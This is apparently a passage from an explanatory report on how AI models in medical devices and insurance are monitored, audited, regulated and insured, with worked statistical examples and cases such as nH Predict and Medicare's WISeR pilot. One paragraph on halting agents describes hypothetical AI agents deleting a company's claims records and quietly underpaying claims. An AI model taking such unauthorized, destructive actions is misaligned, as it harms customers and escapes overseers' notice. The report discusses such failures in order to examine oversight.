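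The result in the second row depends on the maker's plan. Under the directive's preamble, continuous learning can substantially modify a product, which restarts the ten years. But the directive defines a substantial modification first by reference to product-safety law, and the AI Act exempts learning that the provider planned and documented. If the change in October 2030 fell within that exemption, the ten years would probably run from 2029. A plan meant to make updates easier could therefore leave the patient with less time to sue. To restart the ten years, the patient's lawyer would have to argue that the plan did not cover a change that made the device miss tumors.

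### Do the rules block good updates or admit bad ones?

Industry groups mostly worry about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* argues that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. In *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, Pennic (2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, wants the FDA to use such plans for generative AI while holding manufacturers accountable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay useful tools and discourage investment. These groups have a commercial interest, but faster changes can also help patients, as earlier corrections from commercial manufacturers would have done.

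Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes concentrating special monitoring on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could do meaningful harm, and leaving the rest to ordinary safety processes. This would save effort, but unpredictability is a poor indicator of hidden errors. Epic's first sepsis model always gave the same score for the same inputs, yet it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan's hospitals.

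The opposite worry is that advance approval lets a maker release changes based on its own tests. As the imagined wrist device shows, such tests can miss a drop in performance for a small group of patients. Once the update is in use, a regulator may not learn of a gradual decline. The FDA received more than 500 comments on its generative AI paper, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied.

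European makers of older systems face conflicting incentives. The AI Act's exemption gives them a reason to leave a design unchanged, but the liability directive can make them pay if they fail to supply a necessary safety update. Many safety fixes will be too small to count as a significant change in design, but retraining an outdated model might count as one. A maker considering retraining therefore has to weigh the certain cost of a new assessment against the uncertain cost of claims that may not come for years.

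There is little evidence to settle the dispute. Nobody has counted the useful updates that makers abandoned because of the rules, and too few devices have plans for a comparison of recalls to reveal much yet. At the recall rate of about 6 percent found for AI devices generally, the 43 devices with plans would have only two or three recalls.

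## How are insurers told to monitor and audit their models?

Insurers use models at almost every step of their business. A pricing model estimates what a customer's claims will cost, and an underwriting model helps to decide whether to accept an applicant at all. Other models pick out suspicious claims, estimate repair costs from photographs or judge whether a health plan should pay for a treatment. The uses listed in NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* also include setting reserves, the money an insurer puts aside for claims it has yet to pay. (The NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators coordinate their work.)

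A fault in a reserving model can threaten the insurer itself. California will require insurers to assess how AI could affect their long-term finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026).

### Why the errors last

Some claims take years to settle. Suppose an insurer expects claims on its 2026 liability policies to total $10 million, and expects to have paid 20 percent of that by the end of 2027. If the true total is $12 million, it will have paid $2.4 million by then instead of $2 million. The extra $400,000 could mean either that the claims will cost more than expected or that the claims department is settling cases faster than before, and the insurer may need several more years to tell which. If the claims do cost more, the insurer will meanwhile have sold its 2027 and 2028 policies at the same low price.

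An insurer sees no claims from the applicants it refuses, so selective labels hide its wrong refusals. Customers' choices distort the data too. If every customer costs $1,000 a year, and a model quotes half of them $900 and the other half $1,100, the average quote is right. But the customers quoted $1,100 find a cheaper insurer, and the company loses $100 a year on each customer it keeps.

Many insurers also buy models from vendors who won't disclose how the models work. An insurer can still test such a model from outside by sending it the same 1,000 old applications every month. If a locked model's scores change, the vendor has changed something, but the test doesn't show whether the new scores are better.

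### Comparing actual claims with expected ones

Once claims start to arrive, an insurer can compare them with what the model predicted. For each policy, the model gives an expected number of claims, such as 0.05 a year. An analyst adds these numbers up for the whole book (all the policies of one kind) and for groups within it, then divides the actual number of claims by the expected number. Here is an invented car-insurance book:

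| | Expected claims | Actual claims | Ratio | Standard deviations above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1.02 | 0.6 |
| Electric vans | 40 | 60 | 1.50 | 3.2 |
| All other vehicles | 960 | 960 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last column is (A − E)/√E, where A is the actual number of claims and E is the expected number. For the vans, this is 20/√40, or about 3.2. All 20 extra claims come from the vans, but the whole book looks normal because 20 is less than its usual variation of about 32.

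The formula assumes that the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. That is reasonable if each policy has a small chance of a claim and one claim doesn't make another more likely. Storms and pile-ups violate the second condition. If every accident involving a van led to two claims, the 40 expected claims would come from 20 accidents. The standard deviation would be about 8.9 instead of 6.3, and the vans' claim count would be only 2.2 standard deviations above expectation.

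Under the Poisson assumption, a group that expects 40 claims has about a 1 in 500 chance of reaching 60 if the model is right. Reaching 60 is therefore strong evidence against the model if the analyst already had a reason to check electric vans. If the analyst instead divided the whole book into 25 groups of this size and picked the worst, the chance that at least one would reach 60 is just under 5 percent. With 200 overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age, region and vehicle, the analyst should expect a false alarm of this size every two or three years.

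A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent significance level by the number of groups. With 200 groups, the vans would need 65 claims to raise an alarm, so 60 would not be enough. It is often better to flag the vans as a possible error and wait for new data. If vans really produce 50 percent more claims than the model predicts, next year will bring about 60 again. If the excess was chance, it will bring about 40. If the model is wrong, waiting means selling van policies too cheaply for another year.

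Late claims can hide the problem. Suppose customers have reported only 70 percent of the year's claims when the analyst checks. The vans then have 42 claims, which looks close to the 40 expected for the full year. The analyst has to compare the 42 with the 28 expected by that date (70 percent of 40), which puts the vans 2.6 standard deviations above expectation. For claims that take years to emerge, the analyst has to estimate this adjustment from older claims, and the estimate will be off if people start to report faster or slower.

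This method uses outcomes, so it can detect concept shift, which the population stability index can miss completely. But an excess in a pricing model doesn't show what caused it. The vans may be harder to repair than the training data suggested, or a competitor may have attracted the careful drivers.

### What US regulators ask for

US states do most insurance regulation. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin on AI, which takes effect in a state only when that state's insurance department issues it. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it, and California, Colorado, New York and Texas had their own rules or guidance (NAIC, 2026). The bulletin mainly explains what regulators expect under existing laws against unfair practices and discriminatory prices. The Connecticut Insurance Department's version,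 *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), also requires insurers based in the state to certify every year that they comply.

The NAIC then wrote a common set of questions for examiners, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. It later renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement because people had misunderstood its purpose. The supplement is neither a certification nor a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). Industry groups resisted the plan for a trial (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*), but twelve states began one in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin.

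In September the NAIC widened the pilot to machine learning, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. The revised questions include a separate count of generalized linear models, which insurers have long used to set prices. In a typical one, the insurer multiplies a base rate by a factor for each feature of the customer. A base rate of 0.05 claims a year, times 1.4 for a young driver and 0.9 for a rural address, gives 0.063 claims a year. Such a model is easy to read but can still have errors that go unnoticed, as did Epic's first sepsis model, which was also a generalized linear model.

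Colorado has gone further than most states. Its regulation took effect in November 2023 and at first covered life insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records, and models built on that data. Amendments in October 2025 extended it to car and health insurers. Its main aim is to prevent unfair discrimination based on race and other protected traits.

| | Drift | Retesting | Bought-in models | Records |
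|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bulletin | Assess it where appropriate | "As necessary" | Check the vendor, and seek audit rights where available | Inventory of models, their development and their tests |
| Supplement | Explain how the company tests for it | Give the date of the last test | Explain how the company validates them and whether it can modify them | Version number, start date, data sources and known limits |
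| Colorado's regulation | Monitor performance in a way that accounts for it | Describe tests for discrimination, and review the whole framework yearly | Document how the company chooses vendors | Inventory with version control and reasons for major changes |

Examiners can use the last test date requested in the supplement to decide which models to look at first, such as one that went live in 2022 and was last tested in 2023. Examiners also ask about change histories, according to PYMNTS. The new version includes an explicit request for a full list of models, according to the summary of changes in NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*.

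None of these three documents sets a level of error at which an insurer must act. The car insurer in the example could record a ratio of 1.5 for electric vans, decide that retesting was not "necessary", and still have complete records. This freedom is defensible because a ratio of 1.5 is alarming when the insurer expects 1,000 claims from a group, but nearly meaningless when it expects four. But regulators could ask insurers to write down their own limits in advance and show what they did when a model crossed one.

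In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, made a similar suggestion to the NAIC's AI working group (minutes in NAIC, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*, 2026). When a model drifts, he would check whether the insurer changed a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. He considers a dashboard that never leads to a change weak evidence of control. He also thinks insurers should decide in advance which changes to a model or its data will trigger a new review. When asked about their controls, companies most consistently told him that a human was in the loop. He wants them to produce a case in which that human overruled the system, but has seen little written documentation so far.

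Vendors remain a weak point because they can refuse an insurer's request for audit rights, and a small insurer has little bargaining power over a company that supplies the whole industry. Imsirovic adds that if many insurers depend on the same provider, one weakness can affect them all at once, while each sees only its own share of the problem. The NAIC has been working on rules for vendors. According to Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, a model law expected in 2026 might require vendors to hold licenses.

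The NAIC planned to publish one more draft of the supplement for comment and adopt the final version at its fall meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) gives the meeting dates as November 14 to 17.

### Testing for discrimination, and stopping an agent

Colorado also drafted a more exact test for life insurers in 2023. Insurers generally don't record applicants' race, so they would estimate it from names and addresses. They would then compare approval rates between groups, adjusting for factors such as policy type. If the gap between a group's approval rate and that of white applicants was statistically significant and at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to find out which outside data caused it.

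A numerical limit makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but here too it works poorly for small groups. If an insurer approves 80 percent of white applicants and 70 percent of a group of 50, the 10-point gap is twice the limit. But with only 50 applicants, the second rate could plausibly be from about 56 to 81 percent, so the gap would not count as significant. Mistakes in estimating race would make the comparison even less reliable and usually make a real gap look smaller.

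Connecticut issued AI rules for its state employee health plans in September 2026 (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*) and proposed wider ones in December. Under the proposal, insurers would have to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and would need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Requiring "ongoing" testing is a stronger demand than the bulletin's "as necessary".

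The halting requirement addresses agents, which can pay a claim or change a policy rather than only recommend it. At the NAIC meeting, Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov contrasted a chatbot that misinforms a customer, which staff can correct, with an agent that deletes the company's claims records to free up storage. Imsirovic said that most insurers' agents were still early pilots. He also cited a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England that found the number of servers through which agents can make payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. A stop button helps only if someone notices the unauthorized action, and an agent that is authorized to pay claims but underpays one in 50 would not trigger it.

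### Europe

In August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion advising national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA says insurers should choose suitable performance measures and track them throughout a system's life, with more effort where a mistake would do more harm. They should also keep records that let someone trace how a result was produced. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy, and if a vendor refuses to explain a model, the insurer should compensate with contract terms, audits or its own tests. Like its US counterparts, EIOPA sets no limit on drift.

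The AI Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. From December 2027, insurers will have to assess such a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it, in addition to the monitoring duties described earlier. Car and home insurance are not on the list, and neither is fraud detection by a private insurer. A driver who is charged too much or too little therefore has to rely on EIOPA's opinion and the general law behind it.

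### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known dispute about an insurer's model concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. In November 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Both had belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the US government pays to cover people who qualify for Medicare.

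The families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and cut off payment too early. They put the tool's error rate at 90 percent, on the grounds that patients who appealed got more than nine in ten denials reversed. They also allege that UnitedHealth kept using it because only about 0.2 percent of members appeal. UnitedHealth replies that the tool helps staff and families plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria.

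In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith went forward, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence. The ruling contains no finding that nH Predict was inaccurate or that the decisions came from it. The contract claim may not lead to a finding about accuracy either. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that its clinical staff and physicians would decide, so the families could win by proving that the decisions came from a model instead, even if the model was usually right.

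The 90 percent figure cannot be the tool's error rate, because it covers only denials that patients appealed. If patients appeal 200 of 100,000 denials and win 180, nobody rechecks the other 99,800. The share of all denials that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were mistaken.

Narrowing that range requires knowing how patients decide whether to appeal. If patients with a wrongful denial are nine times as likely to appeal as those with a correct one, half of all denials were wrong. If they are 81 times as likely, 10 percent were wrong. It is plausible that wrongly denied patients appeal more often, because a doctor will put more work into an appeal that looks winnable. But patients who are very ill or have no family to help may be both the worst treated and the least likely to appeal.

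Even when more people appeal, the share of denials that are wrongful remains very uncertain. KFF, a health policy research group, found that in 2023 people in Medicare Advantage plans appealed 11.7 percent of denied requests for prior approval, and that 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Because most denials were never appealed, the share that were wrongful could still be anywhere from about 10 to 98 percent.

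A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available, since the doctor may have sent a missing scan with the appeal. Nobody appeals an approval, so reversals can't be used to detect unnecessary care that the insurer paid for. Independent doctors could review 400 randomly chosen denials without knowing the original decision. The insurer could then estimate the share of denials they disagree with to within about five percentage points, which it can't do from 180 successful appeals.

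### Medicare's approval pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treatment. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes WISeR, a six-year Medicare pilot that began in January 2026 in Washington, Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas. For 15 treatments that the agency in charge considers overused or prone to fraud, doctors upload their reasons for the treatment to a website, and an AI system from a technology company assesses them. Each state has a different company. If the system recommends a denial, a clinician at the company must review it.

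The government is responding to an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of minimal benefit. Doctors were told to expect an answer within 72 hours, but the Washington State Medical Association says that some patients have waited four weeks or more, and others report technical faults and denials that the companies struggled to explain. One of Knowles's examples is Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition. He was refused a steroid injection three times, although his doctors sent more documents after the first refusal.

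Magnuson believes an AI made the decision, while the program's rules require a human to have confirmed it. Both may be true if the reviewer had little time and simply accepted the output. In InsuranceNewsNet's *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers*, the head of Connecticut's association of health plans likewise says that care decisions remain in the "domain of humans". A reviewer who confirms 99.9 percent of denials in under a minute each adds very little, so an auditor could test such statements by measuring how often reviewers disagree with the system and how long they spend on each case.

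The complaints are good evidence of delay, because doctors know when they asked and when they got an answer. They don't show how often the system is wrong, and they can't show whether the pilot also stopped treatments that wouldn't have helped patients. Another concern is that Medicare pays the six companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for quality, so a wrongful denial that nobody contests can look like a success. As with the health-cost algorithm, money is used as a proxy for what patients need.

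### When another company's model fails

Insurers also pay for the mistakes of other companies' models. A business that uses a faulty model may have a general liability policy, which covers injury and property damage, and a professional liability policy, which covers financial losses from its bad advice or services. Insurers wrote most such policies before AI was a concern, and many don't mention it. If a builder follows a chatbot's wrong instructions and a wall collapses, the insurer may well have to pay under a policy that covers collapsing walls, even though it didn't account for the risk of chatbot errors when it set the premium.

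Some insurers have responded with exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. These apply to generative AI, so they would remove cover for the chatbot's advice but not for an error by a fraud score or a sepsis model. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, wrote an exclusion for professional and directors' policies that applies to almost any use of AI. An insurer using that wording could dispute a claim because an employee had used an AI tool to draft one paragraph of a report.

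Other insurers sell cover for the model itself. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The customer and the insurer agree on how well the model should perform, and the policy pays for losses if the model does much worse. For example, it might pay if a chatbot goes from answering 95 percent of questions correctly to 85 percent.

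Such a policy requires a measurement that both sides accept. If the agreed limit is a 10 percent error rate and they check 200 cases, a model with a true error rate of 10 percent could easily have a measured rate anywhere from 6 to 14 percent. The contract therefore has to specify the sample, the labels and the date. A policy based on average performance will also not pay for a fault confined to a small group, like the one with farm machinery claims.

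The insurer has the opposite problem, because a single fault may affect all its customers. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of a claim each year. If their models fail independently, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same vendor's model, it may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs far more capital, and years without claims are almost no evidence that its prices are adequate.

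### Which year's policy pays?

A long delay before an error is discovered can determine whether anyone is insured for the harm. General liability policies usually pay according to when the harm occurred, while professional liability policies are usually "claims-made", meaning that the policy in force when the victim makes the claim applies.

A hypothetical software company renews its insurance every January. In March 2024 it releases an update with a hidden error. The error causes a customer a loss in June 2025. In January 2026 the company's insurer adds an AI exclusion to the policy. In February 2027 the customer discovers the cause of the loss and demands compensation.

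| Type of policy | Year that counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Based on when the harm occurred | 2025 | The policy doesn't mention AI and may pay |
| Claims-made | 2027 | The exclusion applies and the company pays |
| Claims-made, but the company reported the suspected fault in 2025 | 2025 | The policy doesn't mention AI and may pay |

Claims-made policies often also cover only mistakes made after a set date. If that date in the 2027 policy were January 1, 2025, the policy would not cover the March 2024 update, even without an AI exclusion. Harm that builds up over several years is even harder to assign, and courts differ on how to divide it among the policies.

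The third row gives companies a financial reason to monitor their models. Many claims-made policies let a customer report circumstances that might lead to a claim, and treat any later claim as if it had been made in the year of the report. A company that found the error in December 2025 and told its insurer before the renewal could still be covered for a claim made in 2027. If its monitoring had raised an alarm that month and the company had not told its insurer, it could lose that protection, and a later insurer could refuse to pay because the company already knew about the problem.
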